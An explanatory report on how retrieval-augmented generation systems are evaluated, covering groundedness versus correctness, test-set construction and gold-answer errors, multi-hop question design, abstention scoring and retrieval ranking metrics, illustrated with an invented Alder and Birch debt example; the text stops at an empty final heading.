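# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation: whether answers are grounded in the retrieved passages, and whether the retriever or the generator is at fault

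## What does a retrieval-augmented system do, and what is there to test?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever picks a few short texts from a document collection, and a language model, the generator, uses them to answer a question. The aim is to draw on knowledge that the model's training did not cover. Training ends on some date and rarely includes a client's files or a product catalogue, but the system's operator can add documents to the collection at any time. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge outside its parameters. Evaluating such a system means finding out whether its answers are right, whether they are supported by the retrieved texts, and which component needs fixing when they fail.

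Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the method and set out its basic design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that a question and a passage that answers it tend to have similar vectors. For each question, the system retrieved the best-matching passages (five or ten during training), and BART, a generator with 400 million parameters, wrote an answer from the question and the passages. On Natural Questions, a test set of real search queries, 44.5% of the answers exactly matched the expected ones. The best closed-book model in the comparison, which answered without passages, had 11 billion parameters and scored 36.6%. Those scores are now dated, but systems still divide the work between a retriever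 and a generator.

### From documents to an answer

A present-day system works in five steps: splitting, indexing, retrieval, reranking and generation. Splitting and indexing happen before anyone asks a question.

Whole documents are too long to search or to give to the generator, so the system splits them into passages (many sources write "chunks"). The simplest way is to cut after a fixed number of words, wherever that falls in the text. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) collects failures from a pipeline built on the pattern that industry uses. In one, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The expected reason was that the country faces the ocean where 60% of typhoons form, but the split had separated the passage containing it from the sentence before, so the passage referred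 only to "the country". The retriever scored the passage low, and the generator gave a vague answer about location, climate and topography, which would look like the generator's fault to anyone who saw only the answer.

Indexing prepares the passages for search. A sparse index records which words occur in which passage, and a dense index stores a vector for each passage. The retriever then scores passages against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones. BM25, the standard sparse method, matches exact terms and misses passages that make the same point in different words. Dense retrieval handles paraphrase but is less reliable for rare strings such as names and identifiers. Many systems run both and merge the two rankings.

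The retriever returns many candidate passages at this stage, so a slower model, the reranker, often reads the question alongside each one and reorders the list. Only the top few go on to the generator. Since a reranker also selects passages, this report counts it as part of the retriever.

The passages that remain make up the context. The system usually puts them in the generator's prompt with the question, often with an instruction to answer only from them. The generator still has its parametric knowledge, the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, and this causes much of the difficulty in testing these systems. In newer "agentic" systems, the generator also decides whether to search, what query to use and when to stop, so the steps can repeat in an order that isn't fixed in advance.

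### One score, several possible faults

Three of the failures that Leung and colleagues report have nearly the same wrong answer but different causes. Each question asked about the prison sentences of two defendants, and each answer gave one defendant four years and no term for the other. In the first case, the retriever returned passages about both defendants' cases but missed the one stating the second prison sentence. In the second, the retriever found the right passage but the reranker ranked it below the cut-off. Leung and colleagues attribute the third failure to the generator, which confused the facts about the two people. A score for the final answer marks all three wrong without identifying the cause, although the repairs have little in common, and a better reranker would not help a generator that misreads the passages it receives.

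Tang and colleagues point out that a test of final answers alone cannot distinguish evidence the generator ignored from evidence the retriever never found. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a stage between retrieval and generation, "packing", where evidence can fail to reach the final context. Leung and colleagues distinguish 16 types of error.

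A correct answer can also hide a retrieval failure. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those passages may have held a useful clue, but otherwise the generator relied on its parametric knowledge, so crediting the retriever would be a mistake.

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of people who evaluate these systems. A single score works well for users choosing among finished products, but it is almost useless for finding the causes of mistakes, which developers need to know.

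### Four texts and the relations between them

A test can draw on four texts: the question, the context, the system's answer and the gold answer, which the test set treats as correct. Every measure compares some of these texts with each other. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines its measures pair by pair. Three of these comparisons matter most.

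Comparing the context with the question shows whether the system had enough information to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it holds all the information needed for a definite answer. The definition does not refer to the gold answer, so a context that clearly states a falsehood can be sufficient even though the answer it supports is wrong.

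Faithfulness, also called groundedness, is the share of the answer's claims that the context supports. Correctness is how well the answer matches the gold answer. Outside a test set there is no gold answer, so the operator of a live system can check sufficiency and faithfulness but cannot directly check correctness. This is one reason people are tempted to use faithfulness as a substitute for correctness, even though an answer can have either one without the other.

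An answer can be faithful to its context and still be wrong if the context misleads the generator. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, sampled 100 factual questions. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 74 correctly with no passages. When given three false passages per question, written by another model to sound like an encyclopedia, it failed on 42 of those 74. With one false passage among three, it failed on 31. But it also failed on 28 when all three passages came straight from Wikipedia through an unchecked automatic search, so the falsehoods account for about 14 of the 42 failures. Yigit-Sert graded correctness, not faithfulness, so it is a natural inference, but not a measured result, that GPT-4o's wrong answers repeated the false passages.

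Retrieval can also cause a failure when no passage is false. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) asked a generator, "What team did Kaepernick play for?" Without passages, it answered the San Francisco 49ers. When told to answer only from retrieved passages, which did not contain the answer, it replied that there was not enough information. This abstention, a reply that declines to answer for lack of evidence, is fully faithful to the passages but counts as wrong against the gold answer. Over the whole test, the generator was about six points more accurate without context than with the retrieved context. The gap is approximate because the run without context needed a different instruction, and a set of facts from outside the model's training would probably give a different result.

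The opposite case, an output that is correct but unfaithful to its source, is older than retrieval-augmented generation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied models that summarise news articles in one sentence. One article described the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary correctly put the election in 2016, a date it can only have drawn from its training. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination. Over 90% of the material that the models added from outside the articles was wrong.

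People disagree about whether a true but unsupported statement is a fault. Maynez and colleagues defended such statements in summaries, arguing that a good summary may draw on background knowledge. Ru and colleagues count them against a generator when the system is supposed to rely only on its context. Whether the lack of support matters depends on what the reader needs. Someone who only wants a true sentence loses nothing, but a lawyer or an auditor who has to trace the sentence to a document cannot use it, and cannot tell it from a fabrication by looking.

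It is also hard to predict whether a given generator will rely on the retrieved passages or on its parametric knowledge. The generator in *In RAG We Trust?* never fell back on its parametric knowledge, even when the passages were irrelevant. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), the most common failure was that generators used parametric knowledge instead of the retrieved evidence. This happened in 28.4% of cases, about four times as often as the evidence itself failed. The results do not contradict each other, because the two studies differ in model, instruction and subject matter, but testers have to measure this behaviour in their own system.

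### Claims, entailment and grading models

Real answers run to several sentences and mix good statements with bad ones, so most recent methods split an answer into claims instead of judging the whole answer right or wrong. A claim is one statement that can be checked by itself. Ru and colleagues use an extractor to turn a text into a list of claims, and a checker to decide whether a reference text entails a given claim.

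A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is, so it is not enough for both to be about the same subject. Joren and colleagues give the example of a context which states that Bob's mother was born in New York. This does not entail that Bob was born there. If the context adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it does, although no single sentence says where Bob was born. Entailment does not depend on whether the text is actually true. The same check can test faithfulness, using the context as the reference text, or correctness, using the gold answer.

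Earlier evaluations instead measured word overlap, often with ROUGE-1, which compares the single words in a machine's text with those in a human's. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that "Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. The article was about Zac Goldsmith, and nobody in it had yet won the election. The summary still scored 45.7, higher than another summary that correctly described the election as upcoming. In their comparison, entailment scores matched human judgements of faithfulness better than word overlap did.

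Checking every claim by hand is slow, so testers now mostly use a grading model (an "LLM judge" in the literature), a language model that receives the texts with written instructions and returns a verdict. An early prompt, in *ARES* (2023), tells the model to fail any answer that adds to or contradicts the document, and to return only yes or no. The prompt in *RAGtifier* (2025) includes the question, the gold answer, a gold passage, the retrieved passages and the system's answer, and the grading model returns two scores. Correctness runs from −1 for a wrong answer to 2 for a right one with nothing irrelevant in it, with 0 for an abstention. Faithfulness runs from −1 to 1. An answer that copies a false passage word for word should score 1 for faithfulness and −1 for correctness. Grading models also make mistakes.

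### The Alder and Birch question

An invented example, small enough to work through by hand, contains all of these relations. A user asks which of two companies, Alder or Birch, cut its debt more in 2024, how much each cut, and how Birch paid for its reduction. The collection contains five passages that are relevant or seem to be, and the retriever returns four of them.

| Passage | Source | Content | Returned? |
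|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Alder's annual report | Alder cut its debt by $30m | Yes, ranked 1 |
| P2 | A mistaken news item | Alder cut its debt by $70m | Yes, ranked 2 |
| P3 | A report on Birch's sales | Nothing about debt | Yes, ranked 3 |
| P4 | A report on Birch's plant sale | Birch sold a plant to pay for its debt cut; no amount given | Yes, ranked 4 |
| P5 | Birch's annual report | Birch cut its debt by $50m | No |

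The gold passages, which the test set marks as needed, are P1, P4 and P5. The gold answer contains four claims, g1 to g4, and the system's answer contains four, a1 to a4.

| Point at issue | Gold claim | System's claim | Correct? | Supported by the context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's cut | g1: $30m | a1: $70m | No | Yes, by P2 |
| Birch's cut | g2: $50m | a2: $50m | Yes | No |
| Who cut more | g3: Birch | a3: Alder | No | No |
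| How Birch paid | g4: it sold a plant | a4: it sold a plant | Yes | Yes, by P4 |

Leung and colleagues report two such failures on questions that compare two companies. In one, all the top-ranked passages were about the same company. In the other, the question was which company had reduced its liabilities more. The generator picked the right company but added two figures together and gave the reduction as $50 million instead of $30 million.

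The four claims of the invented answer cover every combination of correct or not and supported or not. The passage ranked first gave Alder's true figure, but the generator used the one in the news item. A grader who stops reading at P2 will mark a1 as supported, although P1 contradicts it. Claim a3 follows from a1 and a2, since 70 is more than 50, but no retrieved passage gives Birch's total, so the context cannot support the comparison. We can't tell from the answer whether the generator learned Birch's figure in a2 during training or produced a plausible round number that happened to be right.

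## What are answers checked against, and what must a test set contain?

The verdicts on the Alder and Birch answer relied on four gold claims that somebody had to write. Whoever builds a test set picks the questions, writes or collects the gold answers, marks the gold passages and chooses the corpus, the collection of documents the system may search. If they get one of these wrong, the system's score drops.

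### What a test item contains

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) is still a standard test set. One of its questions asks for the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. The gold answer is Malfunkshun. The two gold passages are opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One identifies the member as the singer Andrew Wood, and the other names Malfunkshun as a band he sang in. The question writers also marked the sentences that establish the answer, five in this case.

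Whether a wrong answer can be the retriever's fault depends on what the system has to search. In one version of the HotpotQA test, the system receives ten paragraphs, the two gold ones and eight that a keyword search returned for the question. A wrong answer can't be the retriever's fault in this version, because the generator always receives the paragraphs it needs. In the other version, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, so either the retriever or the generator can be at fault.

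The live web is harder to use as a corpus because its pages change between test runs. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) therefore saved up to 50 web pages for each of the 4,409 questions in their test set, *CRAG*. They estimate that the saved pages contain the gold facts for 85% of the questions, and that the first five pages contain them for about 69%. They see this gap as an advantage because a system given only five pages should sometimes reply that it doesn't know.

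### Comparing the answer with the gold answer

The simplest comparison is exact match, which gives a point if the answer and the gold answer are the same string, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It suits names and dates, especially if the test set lists accepted variants. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) still uses it to score MuSiQue, another multi-passage set. But a correct reply written as a full sentence fails exact match when the gold answer is only a name or date. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) instead checks whether the gold answer appears anywhere in the reply, and adds a second score from a grading model. Checking only for the gold answer's presence can pass a wrong reply, such as "Alder cut its debt more than Birch did" when the gold answer is "Birch".

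Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the gold answer, recall R is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Barack Obama" and "President Barack Obama". If the answer is the shorter name and the gold answer is the longer one, precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. Like ROUGE-1, token F1 can give a false answer a high score. If the gold answer is "Alder cut its debt by $30m", the answer "Alder cut its debt by $70m" matches five of its six words and scores 0.83, which is higher than the score for the correct name.

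A grading model can judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Yang, Sun and colleagues accept exact matches and send only the remaining answers to grading models. They average the results of two models from different companies, because a model tends to favour its own output. According to *DRAGON* (2025), such judgments can be unstable.

Claim-level scoring suits answers that are partly right, like the Alder and Birch one. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, count three things: answer claims that the gold answer supports (true positives, TP), answer claims that it does not support (false positives, FP), and gold claims that are missing from the answer (false negatives, FN). Then:

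- claim precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- claim recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- claim F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

In the example, a2 (Birch cut $50m) and a4 (it sold a plant) are true positives. Claims a1 and a3 are false positives, and the gold claims g1 and g3 are missing. Precision and recall are both 2/4, and F1 is 2 / (2 + 0.5 × 4) = 0.5.

Every claim has the same weight, so an answer that names the wrong company still scores 1/2, which seems generous. The score also depends on how the extractor splits the text into claims. If it merged a1 and a3 into "Alder cut its debt more, by $70m", the answer would have three claims and a precision of 2/3, though its content would be the same.

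The choice between recall and F1 depends on whether the tester wants to penalize extra material. Ispas and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country Albert Einstein was born in. A reply that adds Germany's population keeps full recall but gets a lower F1, because the population is not in the gold answer. F1 penalizes a true and useful addition as much as a false one. They chose recall because their annotators had not marked answers down for extra detail.

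Some testers compare meaning more loosely, by turning the generated answer and the gold answer into vectors and measuring how close they are. Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, computed both claim F1 and vector similarity for five generators on 200 questions with expert-written gold answers. Llama-SEA-LION had the lowest claim F1 of the five, 0.217, but the second-highest similarity, 0.766. Their "answer correctness" score, the average of the two measures, placed it just above Qwen3.5, whose claim F1 was 0.303. Staying on the subject seems to raise an answer's similarity score a lot.

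### What gold answers get wrong

All of these methods assume that the gold answer is right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found several kinds of label errors in fifteen varied test sets, including HotpotQA.

Some gold answers go out of date. Yang, Sun and colleagues sorted their questions by how fast the answer changes. The answer never changes for 54% of them, but it can change from year to year for 23%, from day to day for 13%, and from second to second for 10%, as with a share price. A gold answer that can change is only right together with pages saved at the same time.

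Some questions have more correct answers than their author listed. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) examines questions whose gold answer is a set of items. When the researchers checked the apparent errors, they found that the model had often given a correct item missing from the gold set, and that the Wikipedia page did not properly support some gold items. They rebuilt the gold sets by hand with three labels, "match", "no match" and "debatable". The third label allows for questions on which people with the same evidence will disagree.

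A gold answer can also lack detail. Leung and colleagues give the example of a question about the large-scale financing that Vanguard Media Group undertook in 2019 and Energex in 2021. The gold answer gives Vanguard's amount, $100 million, but only restates that Energex "conducted large-scale financing in 2021". If the documents stated Energex's amount, a system that reported it would lose claim precision even though its answer was more informative.

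Measured error rates vary with the set and with how hard people looked:

- Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, reviewed 80 MuSiQue questions by hand and excluded seven, about 9%, because the question or its answer key was ambiguous, incomplete or invalid.
- *MOSAIC* (2026), a test of memory for conversations with images and sound, puts the share of correct gold answers in its released set at about 97.8%. This was after a filter. Among candidate questions that had failed an automatic check, annotators found the gold answer correct only 55.7% of the time.
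- Ispas and colleagues rechecked 400 answers that students had marked right or wrong. The students had agreed with each other 92% of the time, yet they had marked some answers correct that had nothing in common with the gold answer.

Label errors matter more as systems improve. *CRITIC* (2023) reports a hand check of 100 HotpotQA cases in which a token F1 above 0.6 counted as a pass. For a model that only reasoned step by step, 29% of the failures were correct answers marked wrong because the gold answer was ambiguous or incorrect. When the model could check its work with tools, it hallucinated far less, and the share rose to 49%, including a few cases where the gold answer was outdated. The sample is small, but a rise is expected, because fixing the system's errors does not remove errors in the test set.

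Faulty questions distort retrieval scores too. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test on long records of real conversations, has a track of written questions, many of them badly formed. After the questions were repaired, BM25's score on its first five results rose from 0.356 to 0.480 with no change to the retriever. The repairs put words from the source conversations back into the questions, and BM25 matches words, so the higher score may overstate how well it retrieves.

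### Questions that need more than one passage

To test whether a system can combine passages, a test set needs questions that no single passage answers. HotpotQA builds most of its questions from links between Wikipedia articles. If the article on a band links to its singer, a crowd worker can ask when the band's singer was born, and the system has to find the name in one paragraph and the date in the other. Each step is called a "hop", and the singer is the "bridge". About a quarter of the questions compare two similar things instead.

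Workers writing questions for HotpotQA might produce ones that need only one of the two articles, such as "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" The dataset therefore includes yes/no questions, for example whether both bands come from the same country. It also puts 18,089 mostly single-hop questions in an easy part of the training data, after a check of questions sampled from the most productive workers.

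Questions written to require several paragraphs can sometimes be answered from one. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could reason over only a single paragraph, and it reached an F1 of 67 on HotpotQA, close to the best multi-hop models of the time. People who did not see all the necessary paragraphs still answered over 80% of the questions. One HotpotQA question asks for the satirical novel that the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The ten paragraphs provided mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so the reader can answer without identifying the author.

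Trivedi and colleagues explain why such shortcuts defeat the purpose. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets all k steps right with probability of about p^k, or 0.66 for p = 0.9 and k = 4. If it can also guess the last step without the earlier ones with probability r = 0.7, it does better by skipping the first three steps than by reasoning through all four. In a good test set, r is well below p^k.

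MuSiQue contains about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, built from single-hop questions in five existing sets. It joins two questions if the answer to the first is a named entity that occurs in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" give "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Trained models were then given the second question with the shared entity masked, roughly "Who succeeded [blank]?", along with the gold passage and nine others. If they could still find the answer, the pair was usually thrown out as "disconnected". Crowd workers turned the remaining chains into natural questions. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the misleading ones are gold passages of other questions, so a model can't spot the relevant paragraphs by their style.

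A model that reads only one paragraph scored 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. When Trivedi and colleagues left out the disconnection filter, its score on MuSiQue rose to 59.2. When they kept the filter but divided the questions at random between training and test sets, it rose to 85.1, because parts of the test questions also appeared in the training set.

The models used for this filter date from around 2020, and a question that they could not shortcut may be easy for a newer model. Tao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with three current models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took questions that a model answered correctly with all passages present, deleted the evidence for one hop at a time, and asked again. Their "behavioral necessity rate" is the share of deletions that stop the model from giving the right answer, averaged first within each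 question and then across questions. As a control, they deleted a similar amount of irrelevant text. The table gives the results as percentages averaged over the three models.

| Test set | Necessity rate | Accuracy with all passages | Accuracy with other text deleted | Accuracy with one hop's evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
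| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| HotpotQA with plausible false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

On MuSiQue, the models still answered correctly after nearly three quarters of the deletions. On 81 questions from FRAMES, whose questions combine several sources, they answered about 98% correctly, and still answered correctly after more than 90% of the deletions. High scores on these sets are therefore weak evidence that a system combines passages. A correct answer after a deletion does not show how the model reached it. The model may have remembered the answer, found the fact in another passage, or guessed from the last hop.

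Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close these routes. They replaced the names with invented ones and added complete chains that lead to a wrong answer. In their illustration, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in Harbor Museum, and Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in West Museum. A generator that only looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two, and has to use the family relation to choose. The necessity rate rose to 94.4%, and the three models still answered between 68.5% and 83.5% of the questions correctly. About two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched the end of a false chain.

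The rebuilt questions are much harder for older models. On a smaller sample, the average accuracy of six earlier models, including GPT-4o, fell from 65.5% to 19.5%, while that of the three current models fell from 94.9% to 82.8%. A version with 216 questions over long documents, up to 575,000 tokens, separates current models further. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.6%, GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5% and the lowest of the 16 models 26.1%. The same models had all scored between 58% and 72% on the multiple-choice questions this version started from. The new questions use synthetic facts, and the system receives the documents directly, so the scores measure the generator, not retrieval.

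Systems also have room to improve on other recent test sets. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) reports that a plain retrieval-augmented system scored 20 to 27% on difficult multi-hop questions in three subject areas, and 12 to 16% on questions it classes as counterfactual. Adding facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, raised the multi-hop scores to between 33 and 38%.

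Misleading passages are different from conflicting ones. The two museum facts can both be true, and which one matters depends on the question, but P1 and P2 in the Alder example can't both be true. Whoever writes a test item with conflicting passages must therefore decide whether the gold answer should follow the more reliable source, here the annual report, or report the disagreement. Otherwise, a grader cannot tell whether "the sources give $30m and $70m" is a good answer or an evasive one.

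A test set also needs questions that the passages cannot answer. Trivedi and colleagues paired each MuSiQue question with an identically worded one whose paragraphs lack the answer to one hop. A model earns points only if it recognises which of the two has enough information, so a lucky guess on one earns nothing. Under this scoring, the single-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best full model from 52.3 to 34.8. One of the researchers checked 50 of the unanswerable items by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so some of the labels may be wrong. In CRAG, 12% of the questions instead rest on a false premise, such as that Taylor Swift has released a rap album.

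### Questions written by a language model

Trivedi and colleagues paid crowd workers about $11,000 for a test set that covers only Wikipedia. An organisation that wants to test a system on its own documents will usually have a language model write the questions.

The RAGEval framework, by Zhu and colleagues, generates such test sets for a chosen scenario. According to the survey by Gan and colleagues, it scores answers for completeness, hallucination and irrelevance. Its DragonBall set, which Leung and colleagues used to study errors, has 3,108 English and 3,601 Chinese questions in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Some questions need two documents, and some have "Unable to answer" as the gold answer. The companies and patients appear to be invented, which helps because no generator can know about them from training.

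The questions are less natural. One begins "According to the judgment of Hartford, Ashland, Court and Glenwood, Quailwood, Court" and asks for two defendants' sentences. Few users would know the names of the documents they need, and including the names makes retrieval easier.

DataMorgana, a tool that creates test questions, gives more control over style. It lets the tester set the mix of question types, spelling errors and imagined users, such as a novice or a journalist. Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *SIGIR 2025*, describe its use in the LiveRAG challenge, where 25 teams each answered 500 unseen questions within two hours, all using the same generator and the same corpus of 15 million web documents. Besrour, He and colleagues (2025), in *RAGentA*, used the tool to create a practice set in which 78% of the questions were comparisons or had several aspects. That share reflects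 their settings and is little evidence of what real users ask.

Because the model writes the question from a document, errors in the document also carry over to the gold answer. One LiveRAG question is whether barefoot outdoor activity reduces inflammation. The gold answer is yes, "in minutes", with a recommendation that patients play barefoot in their yards for 15 to 20 minutes a day. A careful system that disputed the claim would lose marks. Another question asks for the symptoms of fungal toenail infections, which many pages in a corpus of that size must describe. If the test marks only the source document as gold, a retriever that finds an equally good page gets no credit.

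### Questions the generator can already answer

The closed-book filter discards questions that the generator answers correctly when the tester runs it without passages. This keeps the retriever from getting credit for answers that come from the generator's parametric knowledge.

Trivedi and colleagues built a form of this into MuSiQue. They trained models to answer the single-hop questions without any paragraph, and did not use a question as the first hop in a chain if the average token F1 reached 0.5. This removed about a quarter of the candidates. They did not apply the check to later hops because the disconnection filter already caught some of those.

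A filter of this kind covers only the model used to run it. In August 2026, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, gave GPT-5.4 1,000 short factual questions with no documents and its reasoning switched off, and it answered 28.6% correctly. A tester using GPT-5.4 as the generator would have to remove those questions, while a tester using another generator would have to remove different ones, so the two systems would face different tests. Testers can instead remove every question that any of the generators can answer, which leaves a smaller and more obscure set, or keep all the questions and report the closed-book score next to the main one. LiveRAG did the latter, and its shared generator scored 0.31 to 0.34 without passages, compared with 1.23 for the best team. Replacing real names with invented ones, as Tao and colleagues did, avoids the problem but makes the test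 less realistic.

### Giving abstention its own score

Plain accuracy gives zero to both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a system loses nothing by guessing. Yang, Sun and colleagues instead give 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor errors, 0 for a missing answer and −1 for an incorrect one. They call the average score "truthfulness". Automatic grading merges the first two levels and uses only 1, 0 and −1.

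The change can reverse a conclusion about whether retrieval helps. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval answered 33.5% of the questions correctly and 13.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Its truthfulness score was 20.0%. With web pages and a knowledge graph, it answered 43.6% correctly, but wrong answers rose to 30.1% and truthfulness fell to 13.4%. Retrieval had led the system to answer more questions, often from irrelevant pages.

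A penalty for wrong answers determines how confident a system must be for answering to be worthwhile. If a right answer earns b points, a wrong one loses c, and abstaining earns nothing, a system with probability p of being right expects bp − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero when p is greater than c/(b + c).

| Scheme | Right answer | Right but flawed | Abstention | Wrong answer | Answer if confidence exceeds |
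|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 1 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| CRAG, human grading | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| LiveRAG, as a four-point scale | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 33% |
| Do Rosario and colleagues | 1 | none | 0 | −4 | 80% |

The LiveRAG scale resembles CRAG's but penalizes guesses less, because a fully correct answer gains twice as many points as a wrong one loses. Its four levels are a simplification that participants used in their own tests, and they defined the lowest level differently. *RAGtifier* gives −1 for an incorrect answer, while Besrour and colleagues reserve it for a reply that "does not answer the question whatsoever", which leaves no obvious score for a relevant but false reply.

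For the official LiveRAG score, a grading model extracts the claims in the gold answer and sorts them into direct, useful and useless ones. It then checks each direct or useful claim against the system's answer, giving 1 if the answer entails the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. Coverage, which Carmel and colleagues took from nugget-based grading, is 0.7 times the average for direct claims plus 0.3 times the average for useful ones. If there are no useful claims, the direct ones get the full weight. Relatedness is the number of direct claims in the system's answer divided by the total number of its direct and useless claims. The correctness score is the harmonic mean of coverage and relatedness, rescaled to run from −1 to 2.

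All four gold claims in the Alder and Birch example are direct because the user asked for each of them. The system's answer contradicts g1 and g3 and entails g2 and g4, so its coverage is (−1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0. Suppose the system had given only a2 and a4.

| Reply | Claim precision | Claim recall | Claim F1 | LiveRAG coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four claims | 2/4 | 2/4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only a2 and a4 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
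| Abstention | undefined | 0/4 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the two false claims leaves recall unchanged and raises F1 a little. LiveRAG coverage rises most, because it scores a contradiction lower than an omission. It also gives the full answer the same score as no answer, which seems fair for a reply that is half right and names the wrong company.

LiveRAG scores faithfulness separately from correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1, by checking each claim in the answer against the retrieved passages and taking the best result from any one passage. The final evaluation used both scores, which can differ widely. The team Gravitational Lens scored 0.38 for correctness, barely above the generator without passages, and −0.99 for faithfulness.

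Do Rosario and colleagues apply a heavier penalty, arguing that a company buying such a system expects it to answer from the documents or decline. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products they tested. Their corpus had one document for each of the 1,000 questions, but 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these 18 questions and counted any answer to them as wrong, even a true one, because it could not have come from the corpus. They ran each of the 18 questions three times per product. Out of 54 attempts, Google's product answered 53, OpenAI's 12 and CustomGPT.ai's 9. Google's product came first on ordinary accuracy, with 96.8% to OpenAI's 94.8%. On the penalised score, OpenAI's led with 0.862, followed by Google's with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.767.

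The researchers report that OpenAI's product stays first for every penalty from 1 to 9. With a penalty of 1, as in CRAG, its lead depends on the 18 trap questions. If true answers to those questions counted as right, Google's product would score about 0.94 and OpenAI's about 0.93, based on the published rates.

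## How is the retriever scored, and do better scores bring better answers?

A tester can score retrievers without running the generator once the gold passages in a test set are marked. Comparing retrievers this way takes little compute, but it is only useful if a retriever with higher scores also leads to better answers.

### Scoring a ranked list

The standard measures come from research on search engines. They score the top k passages that the retriever returns for a question, where k is usually the number passed to the generator.

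- Recall@k is the share of all the gold passages that appear in the top k.
- Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that are gold.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first gold passage.
- Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each gold passage, counts zero for any gold passage that is missing, and averages over all the gold passages.
- nDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives a passage less credit the lower it appears. The passage at rank i earns its relevance, here 1 for a gold passage and 0 for any other, divided by log₂(i + 1). The sum of these credits is the DCG, and nDCG divides it by the DCG of the best possible ranking.

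In the Alder and Birch example, the retriever returned P1, P2, P3 and P4 in that order, and the gold passages are P1, P4 and P5.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@4 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Precision@4 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/4 + 0) / 3 | 0.50 |
| nDCG@4 | (1 + 0.43) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.50) | 0.67 |

Reciprocal rank is perfect here although the context lacks Birch's debt figure, so it suits only questions that one passage can answer.

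Published nDCG scores are not always comparable, because papers define the best possible ranking differently. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) obtains it by reordering only the passages that the retriever returned. In the example, that ranking would have P1 and P4 on top and a DCG of 1.63. The retriever's nDCG would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, because missing P5 would no longer lower the score.

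nDCG and reciprocal rank give less credit for lower-ranked passages because they assume a person who reads from the top and eventually stops, but a generator takes in the whole context at once. Trappolini and colleagues placed one relevant passage at different positions among irrelevant ones and measured the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. Accuracy was high when the relevant passage came first or last and lower when it was in the middle, while nDCG and reciprocal rank fell steadily as the passage moved down.

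### Scoring the context against the gold answer

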